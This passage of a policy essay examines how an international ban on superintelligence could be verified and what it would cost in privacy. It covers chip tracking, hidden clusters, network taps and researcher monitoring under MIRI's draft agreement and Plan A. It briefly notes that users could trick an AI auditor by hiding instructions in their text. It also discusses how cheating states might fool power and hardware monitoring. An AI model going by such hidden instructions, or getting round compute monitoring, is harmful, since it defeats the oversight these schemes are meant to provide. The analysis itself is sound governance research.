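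A few very large sites hold the great majority of the chips, so most chips would come under control long before most clusters did. MIRI thinks the search for the remaining clusters would still have to continue, because it believes the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total.

### Following new chips from the factory

Controlling new chips should be easier, because so few companies can make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC production process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. China is building its own supply chain, with Huawei designing chips and SMIC manufacturing them, so inspectors would need access there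 too.

Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly to its place in a declared data center. A plant that could not or would not allow this would have to stop making AI chips. These plants also make phone chips, but inspectors could tell the two apart, partly by the large amount of fast memory attached to AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual production to prevent any country from building up a stockpile and then withdrawing from the agreement.

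One clause would also bar members from selling advanced chips other than AI chips to countries outside the agreement without authorization. The draft defines "advanced" broadly enough to include the processors in modern phones and laptops. Nobody would monitor those devices, but a country that refused to join might find it harder to buy parts for them, so it would be misleading to describe the clause as a control on AI chips.

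Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined where chip enforcement would fail first. They consider today's technology sufficient for tracking new chips. If every other measure failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants, and plants for frontier AI chips are too big and complicated to build in secret. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which would be formidable given what the chips are worth.

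Experience with American export controls is less encouraging. Smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and news reports alone account for nearly 300,000.

The smuggling shows that sales paperwork alone isn't enough to track chips, and that any search would begin with a large number of chips whose owners already have practice keeping them secret. It isn't a fair test of the MIRI agreement, though, because under export controls no inspector follows a chip to its final rack. China also had little reason to help America enforce those controls, whereas under a ban its own inspectors would be looking for the same chips.

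### Why track chips and not buildings?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, argued against registering only data centers and not the chips themselves. Developers can divide one training run among several sites, so even an inconspicuous site may matter. Google had already trained its Gemini models across more than one data center. Monitoring only very large data centers would also encourage cheats to use smaller ones.

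Watching buildings would also mean watching too many computers that don't run AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centers used went to work other than AI. Inspectors who demanded entry to every medium-sized data center would spend most of their time among computers that handle payrolls and hospital records. Some would ask to see classified government networks that turned out to contain no AI chips. The agreement regulates AI chips, which come from a few factories, so it makes sense to track them from there.

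People worried about surveillance have good reason to prefer this approach, since it gives inspectors a reason to ignore most of the world's computers. But the two methods overlap more than one would expect from this argument, and Scher and Thiergart recommend using both. Inspectors can't track a chip from the factory if it left years ago, so they would often find existing chips by finding the buildings that house them.

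Chips might eventually report their positions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a chip that exchanges signals with several distant servers. The delays show roughly where on Earth the chip is, without revealing anything else. Current chips are not secure enough for inspectors to trust these reports if a government is determined to fake them. Physical inspections could begin almost immediately, but they require much more access.

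### Checking what the chips do

Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors must verify that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so counting chips is not enough. Operators could log the work their chips do, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. Cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would add evidence. These methods differ in how much they reveal about customers.

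A cruder method is to limit how fast chips can communicate. During training, large numbers of chips constantly exchange data, while answering users' questions takes much less communication. With slow enough connections between groups of chips, an operator could serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model. Inspectors would not need to read what is on the machines. The method may stop working, however, because researchers are looking for ways to train with less communication.

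If no method gave enough assurance, the draft would require operators to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. MIRI thinks secure monitoring built into the chips is two to five years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) similarly concludes, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify rules on data center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

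Detecting the creation of a new model is much easier than detecting dangerous work by an existing one, such as research that brings superintelligence closer. In August 2025 MIRI judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this difficulty to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a ban adopted now might require much closer monitoring of inference than the draft calls for.

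The draft also permits lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as the data centers of armed forces and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would therefore check a university's 24 chips more thoroughly than some of the computers that rival governments have most reason to fear. MIRI concedes that other members might think the lighter checks unfair. They also weaken enforcement, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so in its most secret buildings.

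### How many chips could governments find?

The most optimistic published estimate is that the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It comes from the AI Futures Project, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander wrote some of the text of Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side can audit. Most chips are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and customer records would lead to most of the rest.

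Plan A treats the missing 1.5 per cent as a possible risk. It calculates that a government that secretly kept that share of its chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them. This is partly why it aims to finish the job by about 2040. On this reasoning, the search only has to find enough chips to keep a secret project slow.

It is hard to know how far to trust a figure as precise as 98.5 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compared two independent estimates of China's total, both about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The researchers were confident only that this was correct to within a factor of ten. If it is right, 1.5 per cent of China's chips would be equivalent to 42,000 H100s, enough to exceed the compute limit in MIRI's ban in under 17 hours. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips is about thirty times that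 number. Inspectors under a treaty would have access to company records and Chinese facilities, which these researchers lacked. But the inspectors would still have to know the total number of chips before they could say they had found 98.5 per cent of them.

Plan A's supporters call its verification "trustless", meaning that it works even if each side expects the other to cheat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that each side would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the other side's opening declaration of what it owns, and that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Friedman seems right about the declarations, because independent evidence such as sales records can limit lying but will not eliminate it.

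Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster. However, Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, using public sources and looking only for the largest sites.

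The number of data centers that would have to be watched depends on the minimum size that counts. According to a 2023 estimate, made before much of the recent construction, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Most of these held no AI chips, and the totals probably missed many sites in China.

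### The gap between 16 chips and 10,000

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments can mostly find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, provided that nobody is deliberately hiding them. Below that size, detection gets much harder because the buildings look more and more like ordinary commercial premises. They therefore write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents (Barten and Koopmanschap 2026, *Is a pause enforceable?*).

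The evidence for that number is thin because it comes from a single analysis. A program examining satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, and the four it missed were all smaller. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better because they have better images and informants, but deliberate concealment would make data centers harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

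This need not contradict Plan A's 98.5 per cent, which is a share of all chips, most of them in very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site searchers could reliably find. Searchers could account for nearly every chip in the world and still miss a cluster of 5,000 chips.

The gap is a serious problem for the MIRI agreement. Its limit is 16 H100-equivalents, and satellites stop being reliable at a size more than 600 times larger. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would break the ban in three days. Over a year it could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, roughly twelve times the level that GPT-4 was the first to pass. That might still be far too little for superintelligence, but MIRI set its threshold low because nobody knows how much is needed.

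A ban with a higher threshold would be easier to enforce with the available detection methods. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes four detailed proposals that limit training. MIRI's is the strictest, and two of the others prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about eight years for a run that size, so inspectors could enforce the looser rule largely by watching big sites. However, that rule would permit training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI considers prudent. The number of computers a ban has to cover depends heavily on the threshold, and any threshold would have to be lowered as training methods improve.

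If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as old chips failed, typically within a few years. Governments would then face one large search at the beginning instead of an endless one. But this would work only if factory controls were almost perfect, and the record on smuggling gives some reason to doubt that they would be.

The search for small clusters would involve investigating people as well as inspecting buildings. MIRI's list of methods includes sting operations against illegal dealers, monitoring of repair shops and smuggling networks, interviews with technicians who build data centers, and protection for whistleblowers. These are ordinary ways of policing an illegal trade, and they would affect a few industries. They go beyond monitoring facilities but are not population surveillance. Supporters of a ban who say that inspectors would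 only look at buildings are overstating their case.

Electricity records carry the greatest risk of surveillance reaching businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Few buildings use 10 megawatts continuously, so asking about all of them is reasonable. But millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as 100 H100s, and a government determined to find every cluster might search all their records. That search would reveal a good deal about businesses such as bakeries and supermarkets but find very few chips. MIRI's own assessment lists power monitoring as useful only for sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents.

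## Would inspectors see what people do with AI?

Electricity records reveal little about anyone's private life, but the traffic inside an AI data center includes medical questions, legal drafts, unreleased software and company plans. Inspectors who only want to know whether a site is training a new model don't need to read any of this traffic, though the inspection methods that reveal the least also tend to be the easiest to fool. If an agreement also restricted what people may do with finished models, inspectors would have to read some of the traffic or have software read it for them.

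### From the power meter to the prompt

The sensitive contents of a data center are users' prompts (the questions and documents people send to a model), the company's code, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Verification methods differ greatly in how much access they give inspectors to these contents.

| Method | What an inspector would learn | Access to prompts, code or weights |
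|---|---|---|
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | None |
| Visits, cameras and chip counts | How many chips there are and who handles them | None, if inspectors stay off the machines |
| Power readings | Whether chips are idle or busy, and perhaps the type of work | None, except possibly code during calibration |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the site cannot efficiently run a large training job | None |
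| Guard processor beside each chip | Whether the chip's memory matches the declared work | The processor has access, but the inspector need not |
| Network taps | Everything that enters and leaves, or only fingerprints of it | Depends on the design |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether the declared work produced the recorded output | The computer that re-runs the work needs all three |
| Software that classifies content | Whether the work broke a rule | The software reads prompts and answers |

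A meter on a power cable can't pick up prompts, which makes power readings attractive for privacy. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could use them to tell training from inference if a government was trying to deceive them. The readings would be more useful if inspectors first had temporary access to the code, so that they could record the pattern of power use for each kind of work on that equipment. Power monitoring might therefore have to start with a more intrusive inspection.

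Slow links between groups of chips (128 to a group, in Scher and Thiergart's example) avoid this problem, because inspectors would only have to enter the building and check the cables. The United Nations listed the split between training and inference as something governments could verify in 2025 or soon afterwards. Scher and Thiergart thought verifying it would be difficult, because they assumed a cheater would have a government's resources.

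The guard processor would take snapshots of an AI chip's memory, compare them with the work the operator had declared, and report only whether they matched. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The United States and China would both have to trust the processor, but neither has a reliable way to prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden flaw.

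### Checking work without reading it

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges use taps to keep records of their traffic, and telecom companies use them to carry out wiretaps for the police. A tap that sent readable copies to inspectors would show them nearly everything users typed.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes how to avoid this. The tap would send inspectors only a hash of the data, a short string of characters calculated from it. Anyone with the same data can calculate the same hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The operator would keep the readable data and couldn't alter it later without producing a different hash.

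Inspectors would then choose some hashes at random. For each one, the operator would have to feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside the same building. These computers would check the data against the hash, run the declared model again on the same input, and see whether it gave the same output. If everything matched, only a confirmation would leave the room. The room would contain at least three separate systems, including one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectors trust, and one from a third party. These systems would have to agree before any result came out.

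Nuclear weapons researchers have built simpler devices on the same principle. The devices analyze the radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only a pass or a fail, which keeps the warhead's design secret. However, Cankaya points out that three decades of work on electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The AI design therefore has each side check the other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the tap itself, using processors that check one another's hashes.

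Some information could still leak. An inspector's computer could be programmed to give a wrong answer, and the resulting alarm would carry one bit of information out of the room. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Friedman objects more generally that each government would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Cankaya's design would reduce the trust required but not eliminate it, since people would still have to guard the room and install the equipment.

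A more basic limitation for ordinary users is that the design protects a data center's secrets from a foreign government, but not from the government at home. Cankaya assumes that, in the worst case, the operator, which holds the readable data, is working with its own government. An American whose conversations were safe from Chinese inspectors would have no additional protection from American officials.

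The design could make that problem worse. The operator would have to store the data, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as inspectors might ask for it. Cankaya considers this an advantage, because inspectors could later examine old records with better software, and a cheat couldn't predict what that software would look for. But companies would also have to keep conversations they might otherwise have deleted, and hackers or the police could get at them.

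### How much of this works in 2026?

Most of the technology isn't ready yet. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, although physical inspections could often take their place. Cankaya calls the 2026 design a working draft and asks experts to point out its flaws. Its basic parts, such as fiber splitters and commercial network taps, already exist. But nobody has built the hard-wired filter it needs to remove hidden signals from network traffic, and it is unclear how to install and power the taps securely. Cankaya has reproduced a small model's calculations exactly, but with software too slow for routine use.

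The hardware company Amodo Design is developing the taps for Plan A. It graded the 17 engineering tasks the taps require and found most either not started or not on track, according to the paper on *Fides*, an open-source prototype of a tap that hashes traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends starting with a demonstration that covers only inference.

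A more elegant solution would be a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that the operator ran an approved model on some input, but reveal neither the input nor the weights. No foreign computer would handle readable data. But in one test that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove that a fairly small model had processed 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. The same chip could do the processing in less than a second. Inspectors might accept this delay if they checked only a tiny sample, but Cankaya treats the proofs as a backup until they improve.

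A ban that began soon would therefore depend on visits, cameras, slow connections and switching off chips. MIRI hopes that on-chip mechanisms will later allow more uses of AI with fewer inspections, and it admits that verification could leak sensitive information. Foreign inspectors in a data center would be a serious intrusion for its owner and the host country's intelligence agencies, but they would affect the models' users much less than a tap that copied their prompts.

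### Why policing use takes more than banning training

A large training run occupies many chips for a long time, so inspectors have many chances to notice it. If a site secretly devotes 1 per cent of its recorded jobs to training, and inspectors check jobs at random, each check has a 99 per cent chance of missing the violation. After 300 checks, the chance of missing it every time is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. At a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. Neither number of checks grows with the size of the data center, provided every check works and the records are complete.

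If only one of a billion conversations asks for help making a pathogen, inspectors' software would have to read 950 million of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling could still catch a government that used AI for a large propaganda campaign, because there would be many violations to find. But stopping every dangerous individual would require examining almost everybody's prompts.

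Inspecting what people do with AI also requires harder judgments. A computer can check whether an operator ran an approved model by running the model again, but telling whether a question about viruses came from a terrorist or a vaccine researcher depends on meaning and context. Cankaya suggests having AI systems make these decisions inside the sealed room. One existing design limits such an AI auditor to answering true, false, unsure or error, which would keep it from repeating what it had read. But users could try to trick the auditor by hiding instructions in their text, and if software screened everyone, a small error rate would produce a very large number of false accusations.

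Cankaya nevertheless doubts that it is enough to measure how much of a site's computing goes to training. The proposed system would record evidence of every job so that inspectors could, in principle, check for any violation. They could also change what they were looking for without installing new hardware. That flexibility makes sense to an engineer, but it is also what someone worried about function creep (the spread of a power or dataset from its original purpose to others) would expect to go wrong. Cankaya asks readers whether the system is designed to do too much, and for a ban that covers only training, it probably is.

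MIRI argues against waiting because a later ban might have to control the running of AI models as well as their training, which it says "would require more invasive measures". Preventing further training would no longer be enough if a company had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. The same is true of a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it might find algorithms that make up for the restrictions on hardware. People who oppose an early ban because they fear surveillance could therefore end up with a later ban that involves more of it.

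This argument is now awkward for MIRI as well as for its opponents. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that in 2026 the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable out of concern that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, then allowed its release again after Anthropic added safeguards. The episode shows that governments already want to control how people use some existing models, though it doesn't show that Fable could cause the kind of catastrophe MIRI has in mind. A ban that started now might therefore not stay limited to training, even if the people who wrote it wanted it to.

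### Would Plan A open every conversation to governments?

Plan A allows AI to keep improving for years, so it has to cover how people use AI. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the blogger 1a3orn argues that the plan's monitoring provisions would make surveillance of nearly everything technically trivial. Nearly all AI computing would go to inference, and optical taps would give governments physical access to that inference as readable text. The AI Futures Project expects the whole economy to depend on AI, so people would be using monitored machines to run their businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. 1a3orn compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

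Plan A's main protection is zero data retention, meaning that a company doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version for eligible business customers. Automated safety systems still check each interaction as it happens, and OpenAI keeps images that they flag as possible child sexual abuse.

1a3orn's first complaint is that Plan A would extend this protection to very little computing. The plan sets three worldwide caps:

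- 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer inference with zero data retention
- 100 million H100-equivalents with "probabilistic" zero data retention, which presumably means that companies would keep a random share of conversations
- 100 billion H100-equivalents with no such protection

If the world reached all three caps, about one millionth of its computing would have full protection and about one thousandth would have probabilistic protection. Only relatively weak models would qualify for full protection. Reaching the caps would require a much larger AI economy than today's, since Epoch AI recently counted only 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. If the caps applied from the start, most inference might at first fit under the 100 million cap. The protected share would shrink as computing grew, so privacy would be weakest when people depended on AI the most.

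The other complaint is that nothing would make governments keep the promise. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal, including the ability of each to destroy the other's computing. It has nothing comparable for privacy. 1a3orn thinks governments could easily detach zero data retention from the rest of the plan, and expects that they would. On privacy, 1a3orn writes, the plan's authors "have a hope, which is not a plan." (1a3orn also objects that the deal lacks procedures for settling disputes.)

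Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would remove the most obvious way to avoid monitoring, which is to run a model on a computer you control.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied in a comment that he said he was writing quickly late at night. He argued that surveillance would be an even greater danger under the project's Plans B, C and D than under Plan A. Under Plan A, he said, more companies in more countries would have leading models, and the public would see much more of how companies train AI and how governments regulate it, which would make it harder for companies or governments to abuse their power. He thought only the stricter Plan S could plausibly be less worrying. He accepted that governments might start with Plan A and then drop zero data retention, but said the alternatives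 carried the same danger. He also asked whether 1a3orn had any way to stop governments from becoming authoritarian.

He also wrote that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with "a much larger fraction" of inference under zero data retention. If he is right, the verification system doesn't depend on the low caps.

The AI Futures Project answered another critic in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* by saying that the American government "can already see what's going on in the datacenters if it wants to". It argued that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see the same things. This makes sense for the code that companies use to train AI, which the project wants everyone to be able to inspect. But giving the public and foreign governments access to users' prompts would be a reason for alarm, since few people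 would feel better about their own government reading their messages because a foreign government could read them too.

People who say governments can already see everything also overlook the effort involved. One commenter replying to 1a3orn noted that American officials can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations when they have good reason to suspect the conversations contain evidence of wrongdoing. Officials could lie about their reasons, but they would have to lie to somebody outside the government. If they had direct access to the hardware, they wouldn't have to ask. Krier had made the related point that Plan A's verification is designed to detect countries that break the deal, not to prevent governments from abusing it.

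Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A by saying that companies already monitor chats and that the plan, with its zero data retention for consumers, is the only way this will ever stop. That claim is much too strong given the caps, which Astral Codex Ten doesn't mention. It does concede that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it. 1a3orn makes a very similar complaint, that the privacy promise could be dropped from the plan.

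### How much would people lose?

Another commenter doubted that Plan A would be worse for privacy than the world's current path. Governments can in theory monitor conversations with commercial models and with open-weight models on rented servers, and few people run models at home. The commenter expected companies under Plan A to compete on privacy, because research transparency would make their models similarly capable. European governments that wanted to use a European AI for state secrets might set up audits to make sure none of them was spying on the others.

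1a3orn replied that open-weight models also let medium-sized companies run AI on their own servers and let consumers buy AI services from companies that specialize in privacy. These options can protect even people who don't normally use them, as strong encryption does. If enough people use encryption, using it isn't suspicious, and anyone who comes under threat can switch to it. 1a3orn doubted that the EU, China or the United States would provide a good substitute. When asked, 1a3orn also thought powerful open-weight models were unlikely to remain legal even without Plan A, but said this was no reason to stop fighting for them. Both sides therefore think this loss is likely either way, and they disagree partly about whether to blame Plan A for it.

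Neither 1a3orn nor Kokotajlo answers the other's best question. 1a3orn doesn't offer a plan that would control dangerous AI with less surveillance, or discuss whether taps that send only hashes would help. Kokotajlo doesn't say how large the protected share could be, or what would make a government honor that protection. A third commenter asked why the United States and China would negotiate Plan A rather than the same deal without zero data retention. Kokotajlo replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are much better than one dictator. He is right, but he doesn't explain why any of those governments would give up access to the data.

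His offer also creates a technical problem that he doesn't address. Inspectors can re-run a conversation only if somebody has kept the prompt, so the more conversations companies delete immediately, the fewer inspectors can check this way. For a ban on training, inspectors might be able to rely on slow connections instead, which work without any record of what users asked. Policing how people use AI is harder to reconcile with deletion. One commenter suggested that companies keep only the conversations a classifier flags as hazardous, warn the users, and delete any flagged conversations that turn out to be harmless. That would limit what companies store, but software would still scan every conversation, and whoever controlled the classifier could change what it looked for.

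A binding privacy promise would also need verification. Cankaya describes a way to prove that an operator has wiped a machine, which is to fill its memory with random data and then test whether the data is there. This could show inspectors that a server no longer holds anyone's conversations, but it couldn't rule out that someone had copied them first.

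## Would AI researchers have to be watched too?

Some AI researchers would be watched under the MIRI agreement, which would restrict research as well as training runs and have governments keep track of the people able to do that research. MIRI itself lists "tracking researchers" among the provisions that a government could misuse for authoritarian ends. Plan A would do nearly the opposite by making AI companies publish their research.

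### Why MIRI thinks chip limits are not enough

MIRI calls restricting research "normally a bad idea". It makes an exception because better methods could eventually let people train dangerous models on home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

Methods can also improve suddenly. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find a very different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips.

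This argument is awkward for critics who fear mass surveillance, because if MIRI is right, governments would watch some thousands of specialists now to avoid having to watch everyone's laptops later. The argument is stronger for gradual improvements, which come largely from big, well-funded teams, than for a completely new approach. MIRI admits that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop such an approach, and the monitoring it proposes would be least likely to find them.

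### What researchers could no longer do

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs
- ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, or of evading the limits on training runs
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip design is on the list partly because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

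An international Research Controls division would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which would have to stop. Governments would agree not to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, and to stop anyone in their territory from doing it. A national law based on that commitment could make it a crime for a professor to explain a prohibited technique in a lecture.

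The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs, modeling the climate or building robots for specific tasks, provided that it does not advance general abilities. But if waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change what research is allowed for 30 days, after which the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. A thesis that was legal when a student began it could therefore become illegal overnight.

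### Who would be watched, and how

MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it wants to stop. Its estimates for different groups, made in 2025, vary enormously:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to building the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
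| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is rough. MIRI added up the contributors credited on six models, got 2,708, and raised the number to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. Even the 70,000 conference-goers are fewer than one in 100,000 people worldwide. MIRI suggests watching chip engineers' employers instead of the engineers themselves, because a small group of engineers could not build a chip factory alone.

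Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, explains which research is restricted and punishes those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials could also interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations such as former AI companies. Officials from the researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct, though that might not reassure a Chinese-born researcher in California who has family in Shanghai.

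MIRI also suggests helping AI researchers who lose their work to a ban. Governments did something similar in 1994, when they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. But MIRI expects that penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, it suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

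Whistleblowers would be another source of information. The draft forbids retaliation against them, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum. Relying on them is probably the least intrusive way to enforce a research ban, since they choose to come forward. It should work well against projects with hundreds of employees but badly against very small ones.

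The most intrusive provision would have members use their own intelligence agencies to check on one another, with methods that include cyber operations and signals intelligence (intercepting communications). Members would also promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring. Arms control treaties contain similar promises, but a satellite photographing a missile base is very different from a foreign agency reading a scientist's email. MIRI says it wants non-invasive checks on researchers, and the draft requires members to respect international law, but international law limits spying only loosely.

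All this amounts to population surveillance of one profession. It is far from the "all-seeing police state" that Haldar predicted, and most people would never notice it. But enforcing the MIRI agreement would involve watching people as well as machines, and its supporters can't honestly say otherwise.

### Publishing everything instead

Plan A calls its policy total research transparency. Companies would do their most advanced research in special data centers and publish nearly all of it, including code and experimental results. They would keep the model weights and much of the training data private. Members of the public could rent computing power in the same data centers to run their own experiments.

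American and Chinese regulators would still ban research they considered egregiously dangerous, but *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that they would be easier to hold to account because the evidence behind each ban would be public. Outside scientists could also test companies' safety claims. Today, regulators who want to know whether a new method is dangerous mostly have to ask employees of the company that invented it.

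Publication should also weaken the race between companies, since rivals could copy any new method immediately. Krier, who works for an AI company, objects that forced disclosure would give companies little reason to invent anything. Plan A's authors reply that discouraging new algorithms is "a feature, not a bug". Krier also fears giving the state so much control over research and knowledge. One of the plan's authors conceded in the comments that it would get governments more involved in AI than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly.

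Publication is dangerous mainly because no one can take it back. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, and that some of it would reach secret projects. It thinks the only way to cut the leakage to about 14 per cent would be to confine researchers to secure data centers and stop them from sending information out. That would be much harsher on researchers than anything in MIRI's draft. The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks because it thinks poor regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects, and it tries to limit the damage by restricting what researchers discover.

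Plan A therefore stops some research too. It would also monitor researchers through a public log of what they did in the research data centers, but they could talk to anyone about their work. It would thus protect freedom of speech much better than the MIRI agreement. But it would be a poor fit for a ban, because a ban that relied on a fixed limit on computing would not last long if every method for getting around the limit were published.

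Both plans would replace the current system, in which companies decide what to keep secret. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside companies, which disclose very little about how they develop their models. A legal ban on publishing would therefore change less for company researchers than for academics.

### The hydrogen bomb article

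MIRI's main American precedent is the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making or using atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. Officials have gradually released a good deal, and Congress loosened the law in 1954 so that companies could develop nuclear power.

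Only one court has directly considered whether the rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and his editors said the information was already public. The government asked a federal judge, Robert Warren, to block the article, and he did.

Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that don't work. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would do serious but repairable damage to press freedom, while letting it publish might lead to nuclear annihilation, which would be irreversible. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence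 reason in almost the same way.

Other newspapers published the information despite the injunction, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case. Warren's decision shows that a judge may be willing to censor science when the stakes are high enough, but it is hard to suppress something that several people can work out for themselves. The difficulty of building a hydrogen bomb protected the world better than the court order did. A ban on AI research is meant for when that kind of protection is disappearing because people no longer need rare equipment.

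Secrecy has worked better when scientists chose it themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. But those physicists were few and shared an enemy, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies and countries, and many don't believe their work is dangerous.

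### Secret patents and encryption code

The American government also suppresses some inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of an agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) counted 5,680 such orders in force, mostly on inventions developed with government support. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a later total of 6,543 and says officials issued 18 orders on purely private inventions in fiscal 2025.

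Those private orders are the closest to what MIRI proposes, and they may be unconstitutional. As of 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists, nobody seemed to have challenged one in court, even though the system had existed for decades. The orders are also a limited precedent, because they apply to people who ask the government for a patent, and an AI researcher can post an idea online without asking the government for anything.

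The precedent most favorable to researchers involves encryption. In the 1990s, the United States classed encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and said the rules prevented him from teaching it, discussing it at conferences or publishing it. A district court agreed that the code was speech and that the licensing rules violated his rights. An appeals court also sided with him in 1999, but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein could publish, but other courts don't have to follow either decision.

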